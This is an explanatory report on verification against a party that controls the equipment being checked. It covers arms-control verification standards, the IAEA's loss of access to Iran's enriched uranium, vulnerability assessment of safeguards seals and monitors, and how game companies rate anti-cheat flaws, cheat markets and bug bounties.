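The IAEA's stated objective is to detect "any diversion" of declared material, but its working targets are to detect the diversion of one significant quantity with a stated probability. It acknowledges that it can offer credible but not absolute assurance. American officials have argued for decades over whether such a compromise is acceptable in treaties that limit nuclear weapons.

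In 1979, US defence secretary Harold Brown defended SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range missiles and bombers, before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He said verification was adequate if the United States could identify cheating "on a large enough scale to pose a significant risk" in time to respond. Each side had thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles would not have posed such a risk.

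Critics of SALT II thought this standard too forgiving, and the Reagan administration preferred the word "effective". But Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, gave that word much the same meaning when he defined it for the Senate in 1988. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty on intermediate-range missiles "in any militarily significant way", the United States had to be able to detect the violation in time to deny the Soviets the benefit. James Baker, the secretary of state, repeated the definition in 1992 for the START treaty on long-range weapons, and added that the United States should also be able to detect "patterns of marginal violations".

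Baker's addition partly answers the main argument for strict verification, that a small violation can matter because of what it reveals. A government that breaks a minor rule may be testing whether anyone will notice or hiding something larger. Supporters of strict verification also say that "militarily significant" is too flexible a standard, since an administration that wants to save a treaty can always call a violation insignificant.

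Both sides could find support in the Krasnoyarsk radar. American intelligence spotted this large Soviet radar in 1983, in a part of Siberia where the treaty limiting missile defences did not allow it. The Soviet government denied the violation until 1989. The strict side saw this as proof of bad faith, whatever the radar could do. Others replied that the United States had found the radar years before it could have worked, as Brown's standard requires.

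People who accept a looser standard also point out that no system catches everything. Demanding certainty would rule out almost any treaty, and without a treaty there would be no limits on weapons and fewer inspections. Stricter inspections would apply to both sides, so the United States would have to open more of its own secret sites.

The disagreement returned in 2010 with New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Christopher Bond, the senior Republican on the Senate intelligence committee, objected that the ten warhead inspections allowed each year would sample only 2% to 3% of the Russian force. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, concluded that Russia could not cheat on a militarily significant scale. He based this judgment partly on the inspections and partly on American forces' ability to survive an attack and adapt.

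The IAEA's formula helps explain how both could have a point. Suppose that inspectors randomly sample 3% of missiles each year and always notice one carrying more warheads than Russia declared. If there are five such missiles, the inspectors have about a 14% chance of finding at least one in a year. If there are 76, the chance is about 90%. Bond was right that a small violation would probably go undetected, at least for a year or two, while a large one would be much harder to hide.

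Gates's argument makes it harder to rate flaws. If the harm depends on how well the verifier could cope with a surprise, a flaw's severity can change when the verifier's own forces change. Severity also depends on the size of the permitted arsenal. Ten hidden warheads would add less than 1% to a force of 1,550 but would transform the balance between two countries that had agreed to keep none.

### Iran's unverified uranium

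The most important current gap in verification is in Iran, and the IAEA has described it mainly in terms of time and material. Inspectors stopped work there when Israel began bombing nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw them all for safety reasons. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) says that the agency wrote to Iran on 30 July to point out that the agency's timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium was one month and that verification was overdue.

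The IAEA estimated that on the day the attacks began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At 60%, this contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* describes this as enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The uranium was in a compound, uranium hexafluoride, so the glossary's conversion time would be one to three weeks, not counting any further enrichment.

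Iran also had more than 6,000 kg of uranium enriched up to 5%, nearly 14 times the weight of the other stockpile. This larger stockpile was less urgent because the material is less sensitive, with a timeliness goal of a year. It contained at most about 301 kg of uranium-235, or four significant quantities.

Before the bombing, inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material, and the IAEA had estimated the other 8 kg from past operating records. Those 8 kg contained about a fifth of a significant quantity. After June 2025, the whole stockpile was unverified.

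By November 2025, after five months without access, the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the material at the bombed sites. The Korea Times (2026) explains this as losing track of material after too long without oversight. As long as seals and cameras provide an unbroken record, inspectors can rely on earlier measurements. Once the record breaks, inspectors who regain access must also establish again what is there. The IAEA said it would need new reports from Iran and its own checks.

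In November 2025 Iran pointed out that the IAEA had carried out 11 inspections since the end of August. These took place at sites that the attacks had not damaged, such as the Bushehr nuclear power plant, and none involved the missing stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%. Someone who only counted inspections would have thought verification was recovering, even though inspectors still had no access to the most sensitive material.

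The IAEA did have commercial satellite images as a limited second check. In February 2026 it told Iran that the images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. Satellite images can't show what the vehicles carried or how much uranium is in the tunnels. The IAEA asked for access, and Iran did not grant it.

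After further American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February, the IAEA again stopped its work in Iran. Inspectors returned to Bushehr at the start of June. In its 4 June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the IAEA said it could not verify the size of Iran's uranium stockpile or its stock of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. After nearly a year without access, it said, verification was "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice". In November, Reuters reported that the IAEA still lacked access to the material and wanted this fixed "with the utmost urgency". By then, 17 months had passed, compared with a goal of one month.

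Governments disagree about who is to blame for the interruption of inspections in Iran. Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, blamed the American and Israeli attacks. Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under continuing threats, and took a similar position in November, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but maintains that Iran can't suspend its safeguards agreement.

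The IAEA has not concluded that Iran diverted the uranium, but it can still call the gap serious because inspectors can't currently confirm that all of the uranium is still in the tunnels. The cause of the gap matters for deciding who should act, but it doesn't change how much material is unverified or how long a diversion could have gone unnoticed.

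## How do inspectors assess equipment left in the inspected state's hands?

The IAEA's detection probabilities assume that its instruments work properly, but many of those instruments spend months or years in buildings that the inspected state controls. Before the agency puts a new type of equipment into use, it therefore carries out a vulnerability assessment, which it defines as a formal evaluation of the security of its equipment.

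The check matters most for equipment that runs with no inspector present. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes unattended monitoring systems that run continuously, all year. A typical system has radiation detectors wired to a cabinet that holds a computer, a data recorder and a backup power supply. One type counts used fuel as it leaves a reactor, in an area that people can't enter. Inspectors may go three months without seeing the cabinet.

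### From prototype to plant

Governments pay for much of the development of this equipment through Member State Support Programmes, which give the IAEA money, experts and laboratory work. The United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory counts 24 such programmes in *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards*.

*Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, follows an instrument from its first list of requirements to its retirement. Developers build prototypes and try them in working nuclear facilities, where they learn whether inspectors can use them and whether operators object. As the design matures, an independent team, working through a different country's support programme from the developers', reviews it for vulnerabilities. Under the IAEA's current definition, the agency may also carry out the review itself.

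Some of the governments that run support programmes also have nuclear plants under inspection. A reviewer who finds a flaw may therefore be working for a government that could one day exploit it.

If the instrument passes, it goes on to final authorisation, where the IAEA confirms that it meets the users' requirements, that someone has assessed its security and reliability, and that manuals and training are ready. The agency starts buying it in quantity only after these checks. The process can take several years, and Haddal and colleagues warn that security features chosen at the start may be out of date by the end. They also recommend another review after any modification, since the change could introduce a new flaw.

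Before an unattended system goes to a plant, IAEA staff run it at headquarters for at least 90 days, about as long as it will have to work between inspectors' visits. They feed it simulated signals and look for faulty parts and wrong settings. This is a good test of reliability but a weak test for sabotage, because a secretly altered system could behave perfectly for 90 days.

### The cost of failing late

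Equipment must pass a vulnerability assessment before the IAEA will use it. According to *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (Brockman, Johnston and colleagues, 2010), a paper from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, when a finished design fails, the developers lose time and may have to spend a lot more money, and the IAEA may never deploy the instrument. By then, member states have already invested substantially in it and IAEA staff have spent a great deal of time on it.

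Brockman and colleagues therefore recommended bringing in the assessors as early as possible in the design, an idea they trace to the General Physics Institute in Moscow in 1998. The assessors work alongside the designers and point out weaknesses while they are still cheap to fix. The developers of the VOID-3 seal, an adhesive label, used this approach.

Brockman and colleagues acknowledged that early assessment costs more and delays deployment. It could also weaken the assessors' independence, because people who have helped design a seal for years may be reluctant to fail it. A final review by a separate team would reduce that problem but bring back some of the risk of a late failure.

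### The attacker that assessors assume

Assessors also need a threat model. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) sets out the one used for IAEA equipment, which it calls the "National Level Threat". Tolk worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and Zendel at the IAEA.

Inspectors assume an attacker with a whole country's computers and factories, experts in cryptography and in breaking into systems, and plenty of time. The attacker knows everything about the equipment except its passwords and secret keys, and may know of unpublished software flaws. The attacker can also reach anything outside a protected enclosure.

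Treating the inspected state as the attacker avoids several of the problems with CVSS and attack potential. Assessors don't rate a flaw as less severe because exploiting it takes physical access or rare expertise. They also assume that the attacker can probably get a copy of the equipment to practise on, so a shortage of spare devices is little reassurance, though it does count against an attack on a smart card. The drawback is that flaws are harder to rank by difficulty, because an attacker this strong might be able to do almost anything short of guessing a secret key.

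Tolk and Zendel were often asked whether anyone had ever tried to tamper with the IAEA's data or equipment. They wrote that without adequate protection, the only valid answer is "I don't know". CVSS's exploit maturity metric has the same problem.

### Can inspectors believe the readings?

Authentication is the verifier's assurance that equipment reports truthfully. Tolk and Zendel divide it into one part for the equipment and one for its data. The host wants a different assurance, called certification, that the equipment is safe and leaks no secrets.

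Equipment authentication gives inspectors confidence that nobody has altered or replaced the device. Data authentication uses cryptography to show that a reading came from the right sensor, at the right time, and that nobody has changed it since. The device has to protect the data before they reach any place where the inspected state could alter them. Tolk and Zendel say designers must plan for authentication from the start, because adding it to a finished design is expensive and may be impossible.

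Data authentication protects a reading after the sensor has made it, but it can't show that the sensor was measuring what the inspectors thought it was. The device signs misleading readings as well as accurate ones, so inspectors also need evidence about the sensor's surroundings, such as pictures from a camera.

To authenticate equipment, inspectors rely heavily on tamper indication, which is physical or electronic evidence that someone has tried to open or alter the equipment. One of the IAEA's electronic seals sends pulses of light around a loop of optical fibre and records every time the loop opens or closes. If someone opens the seal's housing, the seal erases its secret keys and can no longer produce authenticated reports, which the inspectors will notice.

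A seal covers only the place where people are supposed to open a container. Smartt and Gastelum (2015) point out in *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, a Current Survey* that a seal gives no evidence if someone gets in through another part. The container's walls have to show tampering too, but the survey found that researchers had paid more attention to seals than to enclosures. The host often owns the container and may not let inspectors coat or modify it. Ordinary work in a nuclear plant also scratches and dents surfaces, so an inspector may have to decide whether a mark came from tampering or routine handling.

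A fault can also become more serious when the host knows about it. For example, a host that learns of a failed backup battery before it is replaced could exploit the failure. Unattended systems report on their own condition, including battery levels and equipment failures. The IAEA authenticates these reports so that the host can't hide a fault or a sign of tampering. It also keeps any report that reveals a weakness confidential until the problem is fixed.

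### Sharing equipment with the operator

The IAEA and a plant's operator sometimes use the same instrument. At one plant, the operator owns a network of 142 neutron detectors installed throughout an area where it handles plutonium powder. The detectors track changes in the amount of plutonium there almost as they happen, and inspectors use the data.

Tolk and Zendel give practical reasons for inspectors to share equipment with the operator. Highly automated plants need expensive built-in instruments, and a second set would add to the expense and disrupt the operator's work. Sharing can also reduce inspectors' exposure to radiation, and may provide data that the IAEA couldn't get with its own equipment. But safeguards may be easier to defeat if the operator knows exactly how well an instrument performs or can see its data directly. Outsiders may also doubt that the IAEA reached its conclusions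 independently.

An instrument that was secure when only inspectors saw its readings might not be secure when the operator sees them too. The IAEA therefore requires a second vulnerability analysis of the instrument as the two parties will use it. Unlike a CVSS base score, the IAEA's approval for one use doesn't automatically carry over to another.

Shared equipment stays under seal, and the operator can't open it unless someone from the IAEA is there. The IAEA must approve and install every software update. The operator shouldn't see the IAEA's measurements before declaring its own figures, because it could adjust those figures to take advantage of measurement error.

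Operators often find this frustrating and ask, "Why don't you trust us?" Tolk and Zendel reply that the trust operators want would often let them alter the equipment or the data. Inspectors must treat the operator as a potential adversary unless the IAEA's director general orders otherwise. The rule is consistent, but it may be hard on a cooperative operator whose production stops because a shared instrument has broken and the nearest inspector is in another country.

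### Leaving it to chance

Inspectors choose containers at random. The United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory reports that IAEA statisticians also work on methods for planning inspections at random, and inspectors at enrichment plants can make a limited number of unannounced visits.

Inspectors can also choose equipment at random, which researchers have proposed for warhead inspections where the host may supply the instruments. Suppose a host delivers ten detectors that look identical. The inspectors randomly pick one to install and three others to take apart, and they always recognise an altered detector once they open it. The host succeeds only if the installed detector is altered and the three opened ones are sound.

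| Detectors the host alters | Chance that the host succeeds | Chance that inspectors find an altered detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 13% | 53% |
| 3 | 13% | 71% |
| 5 | 6% | 92% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |

The host's chance of success is never much better than one in eight, and its risk of getting caught is usually far greater. But random selection doesn't protect against a design flaw, because all ten detectors would have it and the three that the inspectors opened would look as they should. Random selection also doesn't stop the host from altering the chosen detector after installation, so inspectors still need seals.

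### The Sandia and Idaho study

Inspectors now use digital systems that are more complex than many older instruments. The US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency asked Sandia National Laboratories and the Idaho National Laboratory to spend a year identifying cyber weaknesses in safeguards equipment and ways to reduce the risks. The summary of Sandia's *Cybersecurity Assessment Methodology for International Safeguards* (2016) says that features such as Bluetooth and GPS had given attackers openings that earlier equipment didn't have. It also says that the IAEA's guidance covered computer security at nuclear facilities but didn't specifically address the equipment that inspectors use there.

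Haddal, DeLand and a third Sandia researcher, Turner, worked on both this study and *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, which describes a method for assessing a piece of equipment:

1. Collect information about the equipment, its users and its suppliers.
2. Work out who handles it at each stage of its life.
3. Look for ways that an attacker could gain access at each stage.
4. Propose protections and rank them by cost and effectiveness.

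The method ranks protections and has no numerical score. A serious flaw with no affordable remedy could therefore rank below a lesser one that is easy to fix. The ranking is useful for deciding how to spend a budget, but an inspector deciding whether to believe last month's readings needs to know how bad the flaw is. The researchers described possible consequences, including wrong conclusions about a state, extra work and embarrassment for the IAEA, but did not connect a flaw to the amount of nuclear material a state could hide.

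Haddal and colleagues' most distinctive finding is that the deployment and use of safeguards equipment is "potentially high risk", because the equipment is in the operator's facility. Security specialists consider this period relatively safe for most products, since the owner controls who can get near them. This is the reversal that Johnston and Maerli described, applied to digital equipment.

The same paper also describes use as "likely the best defended stage" of an instrument's life. Both statements can be true, because the IAEA puts most of its seals, passwords and encryption into protecting equipment in the field, where a capable attacker also has the most time with it. Strong protection reduces the risk, but the remaining risk may still be large.

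The researchers also found openings at almost every other stage. Few organisations buy safeguards equipment, so someone who tampers with an order can be fairly sure who will receive it. An attacker might learn from a retired instrument how the IAEA protects the ones that replaced it, or whether the agency noticed an earlier attack. Haddal and colleagues recommend turning off features that inspectors don't need, checking that software hasn't changed since it left the supplier, and keeping control of old equipment until it is destroyed.

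The paper describes general risks and remedies and identifies no flaw in any particular IAEA instrument. It was written, as it acknowledges, with little knowledge of how safeguards equipment is made, delivered and thrown away, and it fills some of the gaps with assumptions from other industries.

### How well do seals stand up?

Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos published much more about its results, though it tested seals from many industries, not only those the IAEA uses. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, by Johnston and Garcia, reported on 94 types of seal, some made commercially and others by the US government. Most were in widespread use, including for critical purposes. The team learned how to defeat all 94, meaning it could get past each seal without leaving signs that the usual inspection would detect.

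Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that the attacks took between three seconds and two hours, with an average of four minutes. In *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) assessed another 198 seals more thoroughly. By 2006 the team had detailed results for 244 designs, with a median attack time of 43 seconds. About 19% of these designs played some role in nuclear safeguards, which could include a country's protection of its own material as well as international inspections.

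The times are for someone who has already practised the attack, so in the terms of the smart-card scheme they measure how hard it is to repeat an attack, not how hard it is to find one. They may also matter less in an inspection than in a freight yard. A thief opening a lorry at a rest stop may give up on a seal that takes two hours to defeat, but a state that won't see an inspector for three months has plenty of time. The state's main concern is whether the inspector will find evidence of the attack afterwards.

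Price was a poor guide to a seal's strength, and each extra dollar added, on average, less than a second to the time needed to defeat it. Among the IAEA's own seals, Nuclear Engineering International puts the materials for the traditional metal seal at about a dollar, a fibre-optic type at about $100 and electronic seals at up to a few thousand dollars. The expensive seals may still be worth buying for other features, such as recording when someone opened them or letting inspectors check them on the spot.

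Johnston argued that a seal is only as good as the way people use and inspect it. Examiners in Vienna judge the IAEA's metal seal partly by look and touch, which Heidi Smartt of Sandia told Nuclear Engineering International is "relatively subjective". Two examiners could reach different conclusions about the same seal, so a laboratory's rating of the metal and wire would describe only part of the protection. The IAEA restricts its adhesive seals to temporary jobs of 24 hours or less. A weakness that takes days to exploit might be tolerable in an adhesive seal, but not in a seal that has to last for years.

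Defenders of the IAEA's approach reply that inspectors don't rely on a seal alone. If a seal looks suspicious, they can measure the material again. Where that would be difficult, the IAEA normally uses two kinds of containment or surveillance, such as a seal and a camera.

This is a good reason not to treat every defeated seal as a hidden bomb. It is less reassuring when the seal looks normal, because inspectors may have no reason to measure the contents again. The second layer is also most important where remeasuring would be hardest. Both layers are usually in the host's building, so they may not be independent.

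### What outsiders can't see

Most results of the IAEA's vulnerability assessments are confidential. Outsiders can read about the process, the assumed attacker and the reasons for a review, but they can't see how assessors rated a particular flaw or which flaws they accepted. When an instrument is authorised, outsiders know that it passed, but not whether it passed easily.

The IAEA has occasionally published summaries of equipment assessments. In 2011 it reported on independent assessments of the devices that encrypt data sent from nuclear sites to Vienna. At the sites assessed, the devices appeared to be configured correctly and to protect the equipment behind them. The IAEA gave no severity ratings and listed no remaining weaknesses.

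The case for keeping flaws in this equipment secret is strong. A software company can publish a flaw along with an update and expect many customers to install the update within days. The IAEA may have the same seal in hundreds of places, some of which inspectors visit once a year. Publishing a flaw in that seal would alert the governments it is meant to deter. A government could use even a bare rating to decide which instrument to study first.

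Secrecy also means that a state relying on the IAEA's conclusions has to trust that the assessors were competent and that somebody acted on their findings. Researchers can't compare different teams' judgements the way they can with published CVSS vectors. Partial disclosure is possible, as Johnston's team released totals and averages for hundreds of seals without explaining how to defeat any particular one. The IAEA could publish similar figures, but its 2011 list has only about a dozen types of seal, so readers might work out which result belonged to which seal.

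## How do game companies judge flaws that help cheaters?

The IAEA keeps most of its vulnerability assessments secret, and game companies rarely publish theirs. But cheat sellers advertise openly, with prices, customer reviews and pages listing which products currently work, so even without the company's help, outsiders can learn something about how well a game's protection works. Here the game company is the verifier, and the inspected party is the player, who owns the computer the company wants to check.

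### What anti-cheat software checks

Two kinds of cheat are the most common in online shooting games. One shows players what the game should hide from them, such as opponents behind a wall. The other, called an aimbot, aims for the player. Both usually depend on reading the game's memory.

Anti-cheat software looks for changes to the game's files, outside code inside the running game, and suspicious programs open alongside it. It also records the player's account and often the serial numbers of the computer's parts, so that a banned player can't return just by opening a new account. Some anti-cheat software runs as an ordinary program, while some runs in the kernel, where it can inspect every other program. Riot's Vanguard runs in the kernel and starts when the computer boots.

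*A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) covers 88 papers and describes the player's control of the machine as the core vulnerability of online games. The player decides which devices to plug in and what runs before the game starts. Most anti-cheat software starts only when the game does, so it has to assess the computer without having monitored what happened earlier.

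A company can avoid part of this problem by moving decisions to its own servers. Alangari and Alharbi describe Lehtonen's experiment with a simple number-guessing game. Originally, the player's computer determined who had won and the server accepted the result. Once the server determined the result instead, false reports stopped working. This is harder in a shooting game, because the player's computer needs the positions of nearby opponents to draw them. The server also can't detect whether a person or a program is moving the mouse, although it can check for play that is too precise to be human.

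Lehtonen rated anti-cheat methods from 1 to 4 for resistance to tampering. Designs that don't trust the player's computer got 4, kernel drivers got 3, and checking the game's files for changes got 1. These ratings apply to kinds of defence, so they don't help a company decide which of two flaws in its kernel driver is worse. Alangari and Alharbi found that researchers test different kinds of defence in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare.

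### The market for cheats

The main public measurement comes from the study by Collins and colleagues, most of whom worked at the University of Birmingham. They examined 80 websites that sell cheats, mostly hosted in Europe and North America. The sites don't publish sales figures, so the researchers estimated sales from visitor numbers and the average price of a monthly subscription. They assumed that 0.7% to 4% of visitors buy something, a standard range for online shops.

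This gave combined sales of $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year and 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month. The top of each range is nearly six times the bottom, entirely because it is uncertain how many visitors buy. The true figures could be higher still, since the study left out Asian sites, cheats sold through forums and cheats shared for free.

Collins and colleagues checked their estimate in a few ways. Court records showed that one site had sold 5,848 cheats for the game *Destiny 2* in 19 months, while their method predicted at most 3,699. They also counted customers in two sellers' chat groups, and both counts fell within the predicted range. But they used the same range for both sellers, although one site had about six times the other's traffic. With the published traffic figures, the upper limit for the smaller site would be 1,244 customers. They counted 1,188, which still fits the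 estimate.

The law gives companies limited help. Cheating in games isn't a crime in most countries, though it is in South Korea and China. Bungie sued several cheat sellers for infringing its copyright and won most of the cases. When Collins and colleagues checked, only one of those sellers still offered a cheat for its game *Destiny 2*, but all of them still sold cheats for other games.

In *Watching the Watchers*, a follow-up talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Collins, Muench and Chothia estimated that about 174,000 people were using cheats from these sites at any time, at prices of $12 to $220 a month. They estimated that the top sites each made about $5 million a year. They had monitored the 80 sites for six months, but 174,000 was the upper end of the 2024 range, and the traffic figures they showed for individual sites were the same as before. The talk is therefore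 weak evidence that the market had grown.

### Fourteen tests on eleven games

Between September and December 2023, Collins and colleagues tested the anti-cheat protection of 11 popular shooting games. To avoid buying cheats and running them in live matches, they wrote 14 tests, each imitating one thing that cheats do, such as altering the game's files. They ran every test in each game's menu and again during play, and gave the software up to two full matches to react. They counted a test as stopped if it failed immediately, or if the game crashed or banned the player in the same session.

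The researchers ranked the games by these results and by how severely each one punished the player. They then collected cheat prices from 21 sites and followed the status pages of nine sites for 37 days to measure each cheat's uptime, the share of time it was working.

| Game | Strength of protection (1 = strongest) | Average cheat uptime | Cheats followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | 1 | 50% | 17 |
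| Fortnite | 2 | 69.8% | 29 |
| Battlefield 2042 | 3 | 87.7% | 9 |
| Rainbow Six Siege | 4 | 83.3% | 16 |
| The Finals | 5 | 83.4% | 17 |
| Overwatch 2 | 6 | 73.8% | 10 |
| Apex Legends | 7 | 77.2% | 25 |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | 8 | 72.4% | 15 |
| Counter-Strike 2 | 9= | 86.2% | 11 |
| Team Fortress 2 | 9= | 100% | 1 |
| Battlefield 1 | 11 | 98% | 3 |

Running anti-cheat software in the kernel helped but didn't guarantee a good result. *Warzone*'s software runs there but detected none of the kernel-level tests. *Overwatch 2* has no kernel protection, but it did well and banned players for fairly minor offences.

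The strength of a game's protection had a correlation of 0.948 with the average price of its cheats and −0.765 with uptime. A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures rise together in a straight line, and −1 that one falls in a straight line as the other rises. A game's popularity had almost no correlation with cheat prices, which makes it less likely that sellers simply charge more where they have more customers.

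### What price and uptime measure

A pass-or-fail test would not distinguish between the games, because sellers offered cheats for all 11. The cheats' price and uptime can still show how much each defence costs cheaters. These measures fit the view among software-protection researchers that a defence can only delay attackers and make them spend more.

Uptime can also show how well a particular fix worked. During the 37 days, the makers of *The Finals* released a small update, and half of the cheats tracked for that game stopped working within a day. A larger update a few days later, which included anti-cheat changes, took five cheats offline for two to seven days before the sellers brought them back. A company could reasonably treat a flaw as more serious if cheats that rely on it recover in two days than if they stay down for months.

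Average uptime can understate how available cheating was, however. For every game except *Rainbow Six Siege*, at least one cheat worked throughout the 37 days. A customer who chose well could therefore have cheated every day, even in *Valorant*, where average uptime was 50%. The average is informative about the sellers' business, but honest players may care more about the most reliable cheat, since one is enough to ruin a match.

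The price of a cheat resembles the exploitation score for smart cards, because both reflect what it takes to carry out an attack once somebody else has worked out how. Anyone can look up the price, whereas an evaluator has to estimate the score. But the price includes the seller's profit and covers a package that may rely on several flaws, so it can't be used to rate any one of them. It would also be of little use to an inspectorate, since governments don't buy methods of defeating nuclear seals on a public market.

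### How far can the results be trusted?

Eleven games is a small sample. By a standard calculation, the 95% range for the correlation with price is about 0.81 to 0.99, which is still strong. For uptime it is about −0.31 to −0.94, so the real link could be weak. These ranges may be too narrow, because the calculation assumes the games are independent. *Fortnite*, *Apex Legends* and *The Finals* all use Easy Anti-Cheat, and *Counter-Strike 2* and *Team Fortress 2* both use another anti-cheat product.

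The link with uptime also depends heavily on the games at the top and bottom of the ranking. *Battlefield 2042* had the third-strongest protection, yet its cheats worked slightly more of the time than those for *Counter-Strike 2*. The *Team Fortress 2* figure is based on a single cheat. The data come from the sellers' own status pages, and sellers have some reason to be honest with paying customers but also an obvious reason to say that their product works.

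Collins and colleagues built the ranking themselves and converted it into numbers between 0.1 and 0.9 for the calculation. Another team might weigh a crash against a ban differently and produce a different ranking. Collins and colleagues also averaged each game's prices across sites, because differences between sellers had obscured the pattern. Averaging is a sensible way to compare games, but it usually makes a correlation look stronger than it would for individual cheats.

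The study left out the analysis that companies run on their own servers, so it may be unfair to the games ranked lowest. *Battlefield 1* relies mostly on FairFight, which looks for statistical oddities in play, and the tests didn't trigger it. Outsiders can't easily fill that gap because FairFight's accuracy figures are proprietary, according to Alangari and Alharbi. The study also excluded cheats that need special hardware, which Riot considers the most effective kind.

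The data are from 2023 and early 2024, and both sides have since changed their software. The uptimes of 50% and 86.2% in the 2025 talk match the earlier ones for *Valorant* and *Counter-Strike 2*, so they don't show whether the pattern has lasted. The finding about price is still the best public evidence that stronger protection makes cheating more expensive, but showing cause and effect would require measuring the same games before and after their protection changes.

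### Acting on a flaw in stages

Companies also show how serious they think a flaw is by what they make players do about it. When Riot Games announced the motherboard flaw, which Gigabyte had rated medium, it restricted only accounts and machines that had shown suspicious hardware behaviour or unusual statistics, rather than locking out every player who lacked the new firmware. Riot said a restriction meant that the computer's settings were too similar to those of cheaters trying to avoid detection, not necessarily that it suspected the player.

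Riot was also considering the firmware requirement for all players ranked Ascendant or above, the highest levels of competitive play. The same flaw would then matter more in some matches than in others. This is a little like the IAEA's separate plans for each state, except that Riot's rule would depend on how much is at stake in the match.

A gradual approach helps honest players, many of whom have probably never updated a motherboard's firmware and could otherwise be locked out of the game. But a lower-ranked cheater who avoids attracting attention can keep using the flaw.

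Ganti (2026) reported in *Riot remotely disables users' hardware with new Vanguard update* that a May 2026 update let Riot's Vanguard detect DMA cards, plug-in devices that read a game's memory directly, and make Windows cut off their access. Riot posted a picture of what looked like a pile of these cards and called it "a $6k paperweight". According to Ganti, however, reinstalling the operating system makes a card usable again, so the cheater loses time and perhaps some data, but not necessarily $6,000.

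Ganti objected that a game company should not disable hardware that a customer owns, and feared that it would eventually do this to an honest player by mistake. Supporters could reply that the cards give their owners an advantage that ordinary anti-cheat software has difficulty detecting. The measure does at least make cheating more expensive. A cost of a few thousand dollars matters to most players, even though ENISA's smart-card scheme would count equipment at that price as standard.

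Nintendo has claimed a similar power. *Pirating games on your Nintendo Switch?* (Morris, 2025) reported that the company had updated its user agreement and warned that it could remotely disable a console used for piracy. An inspectorate cannot remotely disable a state's equipment.

Collins and colleagues explain that some games detect a cheat but delay the ban, so that the cheat's developer can't tell how it was detected. Honest players have to put up with the cheater in the meantime, but the delay is worth it if it lets the company catch many more of the same seller's customers. It also means that a cheat may look undetected when the company already knows about it, so sellers' claims about uptime and outsiders' tests could both be wrong.

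The severity of a flaw also depends on how a company punishes cheaters. Valve, which makes *Counter-Strike 2*, bans detected cheaters from that game's protected servers. Other companies ban the computer as well as the account. For them, a flaw that lets people disguise their hardware is more serious because it could undo thousands of earlier bans.

### What earns a reward?

Bug bounty rules also indicate companies' priorities. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite* and owns Easy Anti-Cheat, used to publish a severity scale that included cheats. On 28 March 2024 it replaced the scale with a list of possible rewards, and the amounts for cheats were the same in the May 2026 version.

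| What the flaw allows | Severity until March 2024 | Possible reward in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing weapons or vehicles to gain an advantage in a standard solo match | High | $10,000 for a new way to change the game that gives a considerable advantage |
| Changing how long it takes to revive a player or use a medkit | Medium | No separate entry |
| Changing how long it takes to open a chest | Low | No separate entry |
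| A new method of inserting cheats or reading the game's memory | Medium | $5,000 |
| A new method of preventing detection | Medium | $5,000 |
| A new method of hiding a computer's identity | Medium | $5,000 |

The old scale is unusual because it rated cheats by their effect on the match. Opening chests faster helps a player a little, while a better gun may win them the match. No CVSS metric makes that distinction. Epic didn't explain why it ranked a way to prevent detection below a better gun, even though avoiding detection might protect many different cheats. It may have thought that avoiding detection does no harm until someone also cheats, or that it could quickly block each new method.

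Rewards are a poor substitute for severity ratings because they also depend on the company's budget and what the finder could earn elsewhere. Epic offers $5,000 both for a new way to prevent detection and for a flaw that lets someone buy a $10 item for $1, but this doesn't prove that it considers them equally harmful. Collins and colleagues told the Black Hat audience that a game cheat can make more money than a bug bounty, so a modest reward may attract only people who wouldn't have sold the method anyway.

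Epic still uses severity levels for attacks that interrupt its services. It bases them on the actual effect on customers and says that CVSS scores "may not be used" to evaluate reports of these attacks.

Valve takes nearly the opposite approach. Its rules of May 2025 use CVSS as a starting point for some flaws, mainly those that let an attacker harm other players or Valve's servers. They exclude gameplay exploits and any attack that needs physical access to the user's device. Valve also pays nothing for techniques that require running the game in a non-standard way, such as with a debugging tool attached, although a cheater can easily do this at home. The exclusions are reasonable for a programme meant to protect players' computers, but they leave cheating almost entirely to other parts of the company.

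Riot's public rules fall between these two. In *Reporting A Security Vulnerability*, Riot Games welcomes reports of certain game exploits, including "insta-win bugs", and says that a flaw most likely qualifies if Riot has to change its code to fix it. Riot uses this test to decide whether to pay, not to rate the flaw's severity. Riot has separately offered up to $100,000 for attacks that use Vanguard's own driver (GamesRadar, *Riot places $100,000 bounty on Valorant anti-cheat system bugs*), but those rewards are meant to protect players' machines.

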